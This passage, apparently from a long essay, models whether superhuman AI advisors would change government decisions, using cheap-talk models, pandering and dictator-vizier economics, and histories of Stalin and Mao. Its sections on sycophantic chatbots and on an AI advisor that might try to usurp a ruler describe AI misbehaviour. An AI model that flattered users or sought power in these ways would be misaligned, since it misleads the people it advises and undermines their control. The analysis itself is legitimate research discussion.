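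The argument depends on how easily others can see that someone has behaved badly. The post compares a journalist who invents an interview and loses his job with one who reports selectively and usually keeps his, because there is no agreed limit on selective reporting. An official who does nothing about a few odd cases of pneumonia can say later that his judgement was reasonable. He could not say this if an AI system with an excellent record had told him to raise the alarm.

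How much this would change his behaviour depends on what he risks by speaking up. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the illness will become an epidemic, and a one in five chance that he would then lose his career for having stayed silent. Staying silent carries a 1 per cent risk to his career. If a recorded warning made it certain that he would lose his career after an epidemic, the risk would rise to 5 per cent. Many officials would then report the illness, but one who saw a 10 per cent risk of losing his career by embarrassing his superiors would still stay silent. The warning would probably also reduce the risk of speaking up, because he could say that he had only followed the advice. Shulman makes a similar point about politicians, who could cite an AI to deflect blame for controversial decisions.

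The record must also reach someone who wants to know. If the city government ran the system, the people with the most to hide could delete its warning or instruct it to serve the city's interests instead of the nation's. An official might also avoid asking the question, or ask a private chatbot that leaves no record his superiors can find. The proposal therefore needs a national rule requiring officials to consult the system and a copy of its advice to go straight to the capital. Only the national leadership could impose this rule, and it would have to prefer bad news to comfortable reports. Shulman himself observes that managing information to shape opinion and loyalty is official doctrine in China and North Korea. Putting their findings on record did not protect the American intelligence officials who lost their posts in 2025.

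The Wuhan argument is therefore strongest where a government's leaders sincerely want information that mid-level officials are withholding. Leaders in that position have always sent inspectors, and AI could let them put one in every local health office, which was never practical before.

### Expert labour and authority

Governments already use AI to do work that would otherwise take officials weeks. When the British government reviewed its water industry, its Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 public responses into themes in about two hours, at a stated cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation*). The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and spot attempts to delay a bill. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI on explanatory notes for new laws. In Estonia, a member of the public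 used an AI tool to find a drafting error that was costing the state about €2 million a month in tax from online casinos.

Rules on official use are generally meant to keep AI from making decisions. In March 2026 the US Senate allowed its staff to use ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot for official work, including drafting, research and preparing briefing material, according to Market Realist's *US Senate members can now use ChatGPT and other AI tools*, which cites the New York Times. Under a policy from 2024, staff may not use AI to make decisions, and some uses need approval. But briefings can shape decisions. In 1962 the Air Force did not make the decision to blockade Cuba, but the way it described the alternative largely determined the choice. A senator's chatbot could similarly influence which options he considers, even if his staff follow the rules.

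Cheap AI labour will help people on every side of a dispute. Stokel-Walker reports that Britons can already use an AI tool to write objections to planning applications, which gives officials more objections to answer. Speed can also backfire where the law requires a procedure. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Gemini in drafting regulations. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warned that a judge can strike down a rule if officials skip the required steps, and a judge can do this even when the rule is good.

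An AI could do little about a clearance of that kind, or about a committee chairman who opposes the plan. It could help a great deal with the many clearances that consist of checking costs, safety or legal wording, where the usual obstacle is a shortage of skilled people. Suppose 60 of the 70 clearances are technical and an AI raises the chance of passing each from 80 to 99.9 per cent, while the other 10 depend on people with power and interests of their own and stay at 80 per cent. With one attempt at each, the chance of passing all 70 rises from one in six million to about 10 per cent. Even an AI that never failed a technical check would raise it only to 11 per cent. The president could improve the odds by working on the people who control the other 10 himself, but he has time to do that for only a few policies at once.

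## Formal models of leaders, advisors and voters

Nobody can test a superhuman advisor yet, but researchers can assume one in a mathematical model. Economists have analysed advisors who know everything relevant to a decision, and political scientists have analysed leaders who know more than their voters. Both kinds of model leave out most of politics, but they help separate problems caused by ignorance, which a better advisor would solve, from problems that remain even when the advisor knows everything.

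### How much an advisor can credibly say

The standard model of advice comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An advisor knows a fact that a leader does not. The advisor sends a message, the leader chooses a policy, and the policy affects them both. The message is cheap talk, which means that the leader cannot check it and that sending it does not in itself make the advisor better or worse off. The two also have somewhat different aims, so they would choose different policies even if both knew the fact.

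Suppose a president must decide how much to spend on flood defences, from nothing to $1 billion. His ideal amount depends on the flood risk, which only his advisor knows, and at first he thinks every amount in that range is equally likely to be ideal. The advisor serves the public and always wants to spend $50 million more than the president does, because the president wants to keep some money for a tax cut. Each of them has a loss that grows with the square of the gap between the amount spent and their own ideal, so missing by $200 million is four times as bad as missing by $100 million.

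If the president believed any figure he heard, the advisor would add $50 million to the true one. Knowing this, the president would subtract $50 million, so the advisor would add $100 million, and so on, until no exact figure was credible. A vague message can still be credible if the advisor can say only "low risk" or "high risk", because it wants to raise spending only a little, and calling a low risk high might raise spending by hundreds of millions.

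Crawford and Sobel proved that communication always takes this form in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by behaving differently. The advisor in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. In the flood example, simple algebra gives the intervals. Measure spending in billions, so that it runs from 0 to 1 and the advisor's bias, b, is 0.05, or 1/20. A president who hears an interval will spend the amount at its midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals the advisor must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would switch messages for risks close to the boundary. It is indifferent when the amount it wants, which is the boundary plus b, lies halfway between the two midpoints. This happens only if

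length of upper interval = length of lower interval + 4b

With b at 1/20, each interval must be 0.2 longer than the one below it. Three intervals fit between 0 and 1 if the first has length L and L + (L + 0.2) + (L + 0.4) = 1, so L is about 0.13 and the boundaries are at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four intervals cannot fit, because even if the first had no length, the other three would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. So an advisor that knows the flood risk exactly can tell the president only whether he should want to spend less than $133 million, between $133 million and $467 million, or more. He will spend about $67 million, $300 million or $733 million, respectively.

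Two intervals fit only if b is less than 1/4. If the advisor wants to spend at least $250 million more than the president does, it cannot credibly tell him anything, and he will spend $500 million whatever the risk.

The three-interval advice is vague, but it still removes 81 per cent of the loss that the president would expect without an advisor. If the bias were $200 million, the advisor could convey two very unequal intervals, which would remove only 27 per cent. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that the leader does better the closer the advisor's preferences are to the leader's own, provided the two communicate as informatively as they can.

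The advisor in this model already knows everything about the flood risk, so better judgement would not help. The president learns so little because their aims differ. If the advisor shared his aims exactly, it could tell him the precise figure and he would believe it, but he would then use the information for his own purposes, including the tax cut. An advisor aligned with the public is biased from the president's point of view, and the further his interests are from the public's, the less it can credibly tell him. Aligning an AI with the public instead of the leader could therefore make the leader less likely to believe it, as well as less willing to follow its advice.

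### What verified honesty would change

If the president could verify that the advisor always reported the risk truthfully, he would learn the exact figure despite their different aims. He would still spend $50 million less than would be best for the public, but he would no longer make the much larger errors that come from vague information, and the public's expected loss would fall by 86 per cent. An AI that served the public would therefore have reason to be verifiably honest, even with a president who did not share its aims.

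A weaker guarantee, that the advisor never lies, might be enough. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which advisors can withhold information but cannot lie. If the president knows that the advisor has an estimate, he can take silence to mean that the risk is low, because an advisor that wants more spending would have reported a high one. The advisor then does better by reporting every risk except the very lowest. This reasoning fails if the advisor might not have an estimate, since silence could then mean only that.

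The supplier of an AI advisor may have its own interests. The economist Eric Rasmusen studied a biased party who uses an intermediary to collect and pass on information. The biased party does best when he cannot secretly pass his bias to the intermediary, because the listener then has reason to believe the message. An AI company that sold advisors to governments could therefore gain by making it impossible to give the advisors hidden instructions. Occasional inspections might not be enough, because Rasmusen found that a biased party who only might be caught may do just as badly as one who can pass on his bias secretly.

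Knowing that the AI system was honest would not change what the president wants. If his interests differed from the public's by $400 million, he would still deny the public some flood protection, and he would know exactly how much. He would also need a way to verify the honesty of a system that understands floods better than any engineer he could ask.

The flood example exaggerates the difficulty in some ways. The president and the advisor talk only once, whereas a real president could compare a series of forecasts with events and have other people check much of the advisor's arithmetic. But the example also understates the difficulty by assuming that the president knows the advisor's bias exactly. A real leader who did not know the direction of the bias could not correct for it. The cheap talk model best describes advice about a one-time situation that no human expert can assess, which is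 also where a superhuman advisor would have the most to add.

### An AI that wants approval

The advisor in the flood example leans towards the policy it prefers, whereas today's chatbots are often sycophantic and lean towards what their user prefers. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, who modelled dictators' choice between loyal and competent advisors in 2011, analyse how this affects political advice in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026). They assume an AI that knows more than its user and cares both about being accurate and about how well off the user believes himself to be. The AI therefore tilts its advice towards what he would like to believe.

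Users who underestimate the AI's motive to flatter them mistake flattery for information. Their political preferences then distort their beliefs about facts, and the beliefs of users with opposite preferences move further apart. Users who understand the motive can correct for the predictable part of the bias, but they still learn less than they would from an AI that aimed only to be accurate, because the flattering AI's messages depend less on the truth.

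An example, which is not from the paper, shows why correcting for flattery isn't enough. Suppose a minister's reform has either a 30 or a 70 per cent chance of working. An honest AI estimates the chance to within five points, so he can easily tell which it is. A flattering AI, with the same error, answers about 68 in the first case and 72 in the second. If the minister knows that it flatters him, he will not be overconfident, but he still cannot tell which case he is in because the four-point difference is too small to detect with a five-point error.

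Egorov and Sonin also found that better-informed users receive more informative and less tilted advice. This is reassuring about presidents, who have agencies to brief them, but it also means that a leader would get the most flattery on the subjects he knows least about. The distortion matters most when a user's preferences and beliefs diverge. For example, comforting advice could remove the doubts of a prime minister who wants a war but has held back because he suspects it will go badly. Scepticism is not a complete defence, because more sophisticated users may interpret the AI's messages better but receive worse ones.

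Another model leads to a more pessimistic conclusion. According to the United Nations University, a team led by Kartik Chandra of MIT argued in 2026 that sycophantic chatbots can drive even a perfectly rational user into delusion.

Cheng et al. (2026) found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human respondents did. Participants who talked to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict with another person became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship and more eager to keep using the AI. Schneier reports in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that participants could not tell sycophantic answers from objective ones and trusted the sycophantic ones more.

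However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that an AI about as sycophantic as the leading models moved people's choices closer together and made their answers more accurate on tasks with an objectively correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that someone who leans one way has often overlooked a consideration on the other side, which even a fairly agreeable AI may mention. Only 6 of the 249 experts they asked predicted both that sycophancy itself would push choices further apart and that a sycophantic AI would still bring them closer together. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the benefit, but participants did not prefer that version.

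The subject matter may explain some of the disagreement. Cheng's participants asked about their own conduct, where praise is tempting and nobody can look up the answer. A leader is more like them when he asks whether he was right to start a war, and more like Conlon and Schwardmann's participants when he asks what a pension reform will cost.

People can also trust an AI's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide on a donation of real money after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but also as more sycophantic. Donations were similar in all three groups.

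A developer could train an AI to give less weight to approval, and by most definitions an aligned advisor would not flatter anyone. But a leader who can choose among several systems might still pick a more agreeable one, as some leaders do with human advisors.

### Leaders who know better than their voters

A leader may believe an honest advisor and still reject the advice because voters would punish him for taking it. *Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts 2001) models this problem. In the paper, a politician panders when he adopts the policy that voters think is best for them although he knows that a different one is better (Snyder 2011).

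In the model, voters want a competent leader but cannot observe competence, so they judge him by what he does. They think the popular policy is probably right. If he chooses the other one, they suspect that he has misjudged the problem, unless events prove him right before the election. His choice therefore depends on how strong his challenger is and how likely voters are to learn the result in time. He has little reason to pander if he is far enough ahead to survive an unpopular decision, or so far behind that a popular one would barely help him. He is most tempted to pander when the race is close and the results will come after the election. A leader who is losing may even choose an unpopular policy that he believes is wrong, to look as if he knows something voters don't.

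American presidents seem to follow part of this pattern. Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise's *Presidential responsiveness in election year politics*, they found that presidents with approval ratings well above or well below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions.

Snyder gives the example of Earl Warren, the governor of California, who faced a difficult re-election campaign in 1950. Warren had denounced a plan to make University of California teachers swear loyalty oaths. Seven months later, while his opponent was campaigning against communist influence, Warren proposed an oath for every state employee. Shotts argues from Warren's later writings that he knew the law was likely to be ineffective and violated the spirit of the First Amendment. If so, Warren already knew what a wiser advisor would have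 told him.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference better advice can make. Suppose a leader must choose between a popular policy and an unpopular one, only one of which is right. Choosing the right one is worth 10 to him, because he cares about the country, and staying in office is worth 60. The unpopular policy lowers his chance of re-election by 20 percentage points, so choosing it reduces the expected value of office to him by 0.2 × 60, or 12.

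If he thinks that the unpopular policy is right with probability p, choosing it instead of the popular one brings an expected gain of

10 × p − 10 × (1 − p)

At a confidence of 0.7, which the leader might have after hearing ordinary experts, the gain is 7 − 3, or 4. A superhuman advisor that raised his confidence to 0.99 would increase the gain to 9.8, and certainty would increase it to 10. Both are less than 12, so he would still choose the popular policy.

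The advisor would change the leader's decision if the policy hurt his chance of re-election somewhat less. At a confidence of 0.7, the leader would accept a loss of up to about 7 percentage points in that chance, and at 0.99, up to about 16 points. Better advice therefore matters most for moderately unpopular policies, because at either level of confidence he would adopt a policy that lowered his chance by 2 points and reject one that lowered it by 20.

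The leader's incentives change if voters learn before the election which policy was right. Suppose they then ignore which policy was popular, and a leader who was right has a re-election chance 20 points higher than one who was wrong. Choosing the unpopular policy then improves both his expected chance of re-election and the expected outcome for the country. In total, the choice is worth 8.8 to him if his confidence that the policy is right is 0.7, and 21.6 if it is 0.99.

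Usually a leader can't be sure whether voters will find out in time. With these numbers, a leader who is 70 per cent confident will choose the unpopular policy only if he thinks there is at least a 48 per cent chance that they will. A leader who is 99 per cent confident needs only about a 9 per cent chance. By raising leaders' confidence, a superhuman advisor could make them much more willing to choose unpopular policies with quick and visible results, even if voters only sometimes noticed those results. If a policy's benefits arrive after the leader has left office, the chance may be close to zero, and then he won't choose it however confident he is.

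An advisor might also inform voters directly. If the press always judged policies correctly, politicians would have less reason to pander, and an AI that published accurate assessments could have the same effect. But Ashworth and Shotts found that an honest press that makes mistakes can make pandering worse, according to Snyder. In their model, voters re-elect a leader who chooses a popular policy unless someone proves him wrong, but re-elect a leader who chooses an unpopular one only if someone proves him right. A leader may therefore avoid a good but unpopular policy because he fears the press will wrongly condemn it. An accurate AI would reduce this fear only if voters believed it, and surveys suggest that many people distrust AI in politics.

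Other models of elections give different results. In *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024), two candidates with private information compete by proposing policies and have a reason to overreact to that information instead of ignoring it. A voter who sees both candidates lean the same way has more evidence than either candidate has alone, so she may prefer the bolder proposal. *Candidate opinion versus voter opinion* describes a model in which voters' information affects policy much more than candidates' information, which may have almost no effect even when it is far better. If that is right, an AI that advised millions of voters would change policy more than one that advised only their leaders.

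### What American voters reward

All these models depend on how voters judge a leader's decisions, and disaster spending is one way to measure this. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether US voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters or only for helping afterwards. They compared federal spending in more than 3,000 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

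When the government raised relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. They roughly calculated that adding one dollar per American to preparedness spending in the 2000 election cycle would have cost $291 million and produced a net benefit of about $4 billion. The true benefit is probably lower, since governments tend to fund the most valuable projects first.

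Voters' response depended most clearly on who received the money. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending pays for shared goods, which may be part of the reason it wins no votes. Voters' short memories do not seem to be the reason, since relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term, or very large ones.

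A president in this position would expect no votes for building a levee, even if someone proved to him that it would save fifteen times its cost. In the example with invented numbers, the policy would be worth 10 to him if he cared about the flood victims, and he would probably build the levee if the money had no other use. But spending the same money on relief, or on something else that voters notice, could help keep him in office.

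A disaster can change what voters want for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, although experts had been warning about their levees beforehand. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents in late 2006 named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as the top concern in rebuilding.

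Later research suggests that voters may be easier to persuade. In a study reported in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino concluded that people oppose spending on preparedness mainly because they lack information about its advantages over relief. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, whose research is summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found that voters value preparedness and relief about equally and that legislators wrongly think voters prefer relief.

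These findings could be consistent with the election results, because people can sincerely favour flood defences when a researcher asks, yet have forgotten, or never noticed, who built them by the time they vote. An AI could help by explaining the benefits to voters and telling them which politicians had paid for the defences. If legislators have also misjudged what their voters want, an AI could correct them, and they would have strong reason to listen.

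## Advice that threatens a ruler's hold on power

An elected leader who follows unpopular advice may lose an election, but a dictator who loses power may also lose his life, and his advisors are often well placed to overthrow him. Economists have modelled two reasons why such a ruler might do without good advice. He may fear the advisor, or he may fear what will happen to him if he follows the advice.

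### Why weak rulers choose weak advisors

In "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), Egorov and Sonin analyse the loyalty-competence trade-off, a ruler's choice between able advisors who could threaten him and weaker ones who would not. They assume that a ruler needs a vizier, or chief minister, who acts in his own interest and whom the ruler's enemies may try to win over. An able vizier is useful because he is better at judging how strong an enemy is, but the same skill helps him judge when betraying the ruler would benefit him.

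A vizier with better judgement can be more dangerous to his ruler, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30 per cent of plots would succeed if the vizier joined them, and he gains as much from a successful plot as he loses from a failed one. He will join a plot only if he thinks it has a better than even chance. A vizier who cannot tell which plots would succeed gives each a 30 per cent chance and never joins. A vizier who judges plots correctly 90 per cent of the time will judge that 34 per cent of them would succeed (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). About 79 per cent of those would succeed if he joined (0.27 ÷ 0.34), so he will join them, and 27 per cent of all plots will succeed.

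Suppose the able vizier's advice lowers the ruler's yearly risk of losing power in other ways, such as defeat in war, by 3 percentage points. If the chance of a plot in any year is 2 per cent, the able vizier adds only about half a point of risk (0.02 × 27), and the ruler should appoint him. If the chance of a plot is 50 per cent, he adds 13.5 points, and the ruler is safer with the weaker man. Egorov and Sonin therefore predict that insecure rulers will choose mediocre advisors. Promising the vizier a reward for loyalty is of limited help, because the ruler can pay only if he survives, so the promise is worth least when a plot is strong.

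Ability can weaken loyalty in another way. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, and whose loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. An able subordinate who could find a good job under the next ruler has less reason to protect the current one.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), a co-author of the 2011 paper called its model a "toy model" and compared it to the simplified atoms of school physics. He thought such models were useful for illustrating events but often impractical for precise forecasts.

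### Why rulers block useful change

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that a ruler may refuse changes that would make his country richer, and so increase his tax revenue, if they threaten his hold on power. New industries can enrich his rivals or bring discontented workers together in cities, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate him once he has lost power.

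In their model, a ruler can introduce a reform that costs nothing and raises output. Citizens then decide whether to replace him. They are more inclined to keep a ruler who has made them richer, but the reform also disrupts the arrangements that made him hard to remove. Any new ruler would introduce the reform. Let α be output after the reform divided by output before it, and let μ measure the ruler's advantage over challengers if he reforms. His advantage if he blocks the reform is γ times as large. His chance of staying in power is then

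with the reform: 1/2 + μ

without it: 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)

Neither chance can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The term α − 1 appears because citizens can get the reform by replacing a ruler who blocks it. Since the ruler's income rises with output, he reforms if α times his chance of survival with the reform is at least his chance without it.

For example, if the reform raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and blocking it quadruples the ruler's advantage (γ = 4), three rulers would choose as follows.

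| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if he reforms | The same chance × 1.1 | Chance of survival if he blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.4 | Reforms |
| Moderate (0.1) | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.8 | Blocks |
| Very large (0.5) | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.0 | Reforms |

A ruler with no advantage over his challengers reforms because citizens would probably remove him if he didn't. One with a very large advantage can reform without risk. Only a ruler in between blocks reform, because he has reason to fear it and is strong enough to stop it.

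Each of these rulers already knows exactly what the reform would do, so an advisor could change the choice by finding a better reform, but not by predicting this one's effects more accurately. If a reform raised output by 20 per cent instead of 10, the ruler with a moderate advantage would narrowly prefer to reform (1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, against 0.7). He would also reform if the advisor found a way to raise output by 10 per cent with less disruption to his power.

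Acemoglu and Robinson also predict that rulers will block change more often when power brings them large incomes from other sources, such as land worked by serfs. A foreign threat makes rulers less likely to block change, because a backward country is easier to invade. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia's government held back railways and industry for similar reasons until it lost the Crimean War, after which Alexander II built railways and freed the serfs. Industrial growth then brought unrest in the cities and contributed to the revolution of 1905, so the government's earlier fears were reasonable. In Britain, the landed aristocracy was secure enough to let industry grow, even though this reduced the value of its land.

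Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that this reading of history is speculative. They had no independent measure of how secure each country's rulers were, and it is easy to assume in hindsight that those who allowed railways felt safe. But the Austrian and Russian records show rulers rejecting a useful technology because they feared its political effects.

### Stalin in 1941

Stalin received dozens of warnings before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. They came from his spies in Berlin and Tokyo, from troops on the border and from the British government. On 20 March, Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent him a report that described several possible German attacks, including one close to the plan Germany used. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it. He dismissed claims that war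 would come that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps German, intelligence.

This conclusion matched what Stalin already believed, and Golikov had good reason to offer it. Stalin had ordered the execution of several earlier heads of military intelligence and had dismissed Golikov's immediate predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, who was known for speaking bluntly. Vsevolod Merkulov, who ran the state security service, mostly passed on his agents' reports and left Stalin to interpret them. In mid-June he forwarded a report from a source in the German air force, who said preparations were complete and an attack could come at any time. Stalin wrote back, with an obscenity, that the source was spreading disinformation.

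The information was ambiguous, however. Germany spread rumours that its troops in the east were preparing to invade Britain, and that it would make demands before attacking the Soviet Union. Britain had an obvious interest in drawing the Soviet Union into the war. Several predicted dates for the German attack had already passed, and Stalin thought Hitler would not be foolish enough to fight on two fronts. Barton Whaley, who studied military deception, argued in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) that the German rumours gave Stalin a convincing alternative explanation of the evidence, as well as adding noise.

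Neither model fits this case very well. Stalin would not have lost power by believing the warnings, but he could have lost it in an invasion. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect a foreign threat of this size to make a ruler more willing to act. By 1941 Stalin had also killed or intimidated every plausible rival, so Egorov and Sonin would expect that he could safely have good advisors, unless he felt much less secure than he was. The main failure was that he did not believe the warnings, and the fear he had created among his subordinates made this worse.

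The vizier model better explains what followed. After the war began, Stalin came to rely on able generals and let them argue with him. About a year after victory, he sent the most famous of them, Georgy Zhukov, to a provincial command in Odessa. Good generals were worth the risk to Stalin while Germany threatened the country, but afterwards a popular one was mostly a danger to him.

A superhuman advisor could have helped Stalin a great deal in 1941. It could have compared every report and pointed out which ones the German cover stories failed to explain. Unlike Golikov, it would not have feared being shot. But Stalin saw deception everywhere, and he would still have had to believe that no foreign power had tampered with the advisor.

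### The Great Leap Forward

In 1957 Mao Zedong invited people to criticise the Chinese Communist Party, then punished nearly half a million of them as "rightists". The next year he began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and industrial output rapidly. According to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), local officials competed to report impossible harvests, which inflated the national grain figure by 88 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1959. The state based its grain quotas on these reports. Between 1957 and 1959 it increased the amount it took from farmers by 40 per cent, while the real harvest fell by 13 per cent. When officials could not find the grain, they accused farmers of hiding it and searched their homes. About 30 million people died in the famine.

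Researchers disagree about why officials went so far. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, attributed it to ambition. They compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below and had more to gain from promotion. They reported that excess grain procurement was about 3 per cent higher under the alternates. These figures are not safe to use, because the editors of the American Political Science Review warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared members who ranked close to the line between the two groups and found a gap three times the average one.

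The evidence for fear is more detailed. He and Wu compared about 1,400 counties and found that where the earlier purge had claimed more victims, officials exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died. The purge did not seem to have changed who the county party secretaries were, so it probably worked by frightening the officials who survived it. Counties that the Communists had happened to capture later in the civil war had more purge victims and more famine deaths, which supports the view that the purge was a cause. Those counties may have differed in other ways, though, and the study is still a draft. Fear and ambition could also have worked together, since both gave officials a reason to please Mao.

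In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the Minister of Defence, criticised the campaign in a private and carefully worded letter to Mao. In Time's *No Dissent*, a participant recalls expecting the meeting to correct the radical policies. Mao did not want to hear warnings of famine, and Peng and his allies soon lost their posts.

In *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Mao conceded to his critics that there had been "a bit of petit-bourgeois fanaticism, but not all that much", and described the party's loss of popular support as a temporary problem of two or three months. He also complained that his critics had said nothing at earlier conferences and had spoken up only when pork, vegetables and soap ran short. They had good reason to keep quiet, because they had seen people punished for accepting his invitation to criticise the party in 1957.

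Uncertainty explains some of this, since about a year of false reports had made it hard for anyone in Beijing to know how much grain there was, and most of the deaths came after the meeting. An AI that estimated harvests from aerial photographs would have given Mao much better figures. But the leaders at Lushan could see without perfect figures that Peng was at least partly right. That August they cut the official estimate of the 1958 harvest by a third while condemning him. In January 1962 Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, conceded that much of Peng's letter had been accurate, but he still accused Peng of leading a faction, and the party did not restore Peng to office.

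Mao seems to have treated the letter as a challenge to his leadership. Peng ran the armed forces, and Mao told the meeting that if the army followed Peng, he would raise another. Accepting the criticism would have meant admitting a huge mistake to colleagues who had doubted the plan from the start. According to He and Wu, Mao had used the inflated harvests to silence those same colleagues. His position resembled that of Acemoglu and Robinson's ruler with a moderate advantage, who can block a change that would help the country and has reason to fear it. The advice failed mainly because Mao did not want to do what it recommended, and the same facts from an AI system would have been just as embarrassing.

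### An advisor with no ambitions

An AI that obeyed the ruler and had no ambitions of its own could end the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In the vizier example, ability was dangerous only because the vizier used it to choose which plots to join. An AI could identify strong plots just as well and report all of them. Insecure rulers, who have the most reason to avoid talented people, would gain the most from replacing them with AI. Autocrats might therefore listen to AI more than they have ever listened to human experts, at least on questions where good advice serves them, such as whether a neighbour is about to invade.

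The ruler would still have to trust whoever controls the AI. Its engineers, the company that built it or the minister in charge of its computers might be able to change its advice, and any of them could then betray him as a vizier might. A ruler who bought a foreign system would also have to worry about another government. Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to take his place. An AI that tried to do the same would be misaligned from the ruler's point of view, and he might have no reliable way to be sure that his wouldn't.

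A ruler would need to keep his subordinates' lies from misleading the AI. Chinese officials exaggerated the 1958 harvest, and even a very clever advisor that relied on their reports would have recommended taking too much grain. An AI with cameras and sensors could check such reports itself. Chinese farmers would have been better off if Mao had known earlier how little grain they had and had cared enough to act.

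Loyal AI advice would not make a ruler accept changes that threaten him. If a free press or an independent court would probably lead to his downfall, an AI aligned with him would correctly advise against it. It might also help him get richer without giving up power. Japan's leaders did this in the nineteenth century, after an American fleet forced them to see how weak the country was. They strengthened the central government, left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to it, and adopted a constitution that kept the oligarchy in control.

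AI could make rulers more secure in other ways. Facial recognition can help a government find the people who organise protests, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson assume that new technology weakens whoever is in power. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja and three other economists matched Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, for both private customers and the government. These systems do not give policy advice, so the study does not show whether officials would follow it.

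In the table, a ruler with a moderate advantage blocks the reform, but one with a very large advantage accepts it. If AI surveillance raised a ruler's advantage from moderate to very large, he could follow good economic advice that he would previously have rejected. His citizens would be richer but would have almost no chance of removing him. An autocrat's willingness to take an AI's advice on growth would therefore be weak evidence that he would take its advice on anything that limits his power.

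An AI that served the public would be in much the same position as Peng, and the ruler could refuse to use it or replace it with a more obedient system. He might keep it for subjects where his interests match the public's, such as preventing an epidemic that could bring down his government. But if he suspected that it was also trying to weaken his hold on power, he would have reason to doubt its advice on those subjects too.

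### Elected leaders

Elected leaders have weaker versions of the same incentives. They seldom need to fear for their lives, courts and legislatures limit what they can gain from office, and voters can remove them if they block something popular. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect these conditions to make them more willing to accept useful change. Some still prefer loyal subordinates to able ones, since a talented minister may become a rival for the party leadership. The American intelligence officials who lost their posts in 2025 had all produced unwelcome findings.

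Elected leaders are least likely to follow advice about the rules that put them in office. Before the 1997 election, Britain's Labour Party promised a referendum on the voting system. It then won almost two-thirds of the seats in the House of Commons with 43 per cent of the vote. The government asked a commission under Roy Jenkins, a former minister, to recommend an alternative, and in 1998 he proposed a more proportional system under which Labour would have lost many of those seats. The government never held the referendum. Some ministers sincerely thought the existing system better, because it usually produces a clear winner. But a more expert commission could hardly have changed the outcome, since the party's leaders already understood that the proposal would reduce their majority.

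## What happened when governments adopted algorithms and forecasts

Courts, police forces and intelligence agencies have used statistical predictions for years. The algorithms are far simpler than a superhuman advisor, but some predicted better than the officials who used them. Their record therefore shows how much accurate predictions influence officials who are free to ignore them.

### Too little trust, too much, and selective trust

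Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even if they had also seen the algorithm outperform the human. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure can encourage automation bias, while having to answer for a decision reduces it.

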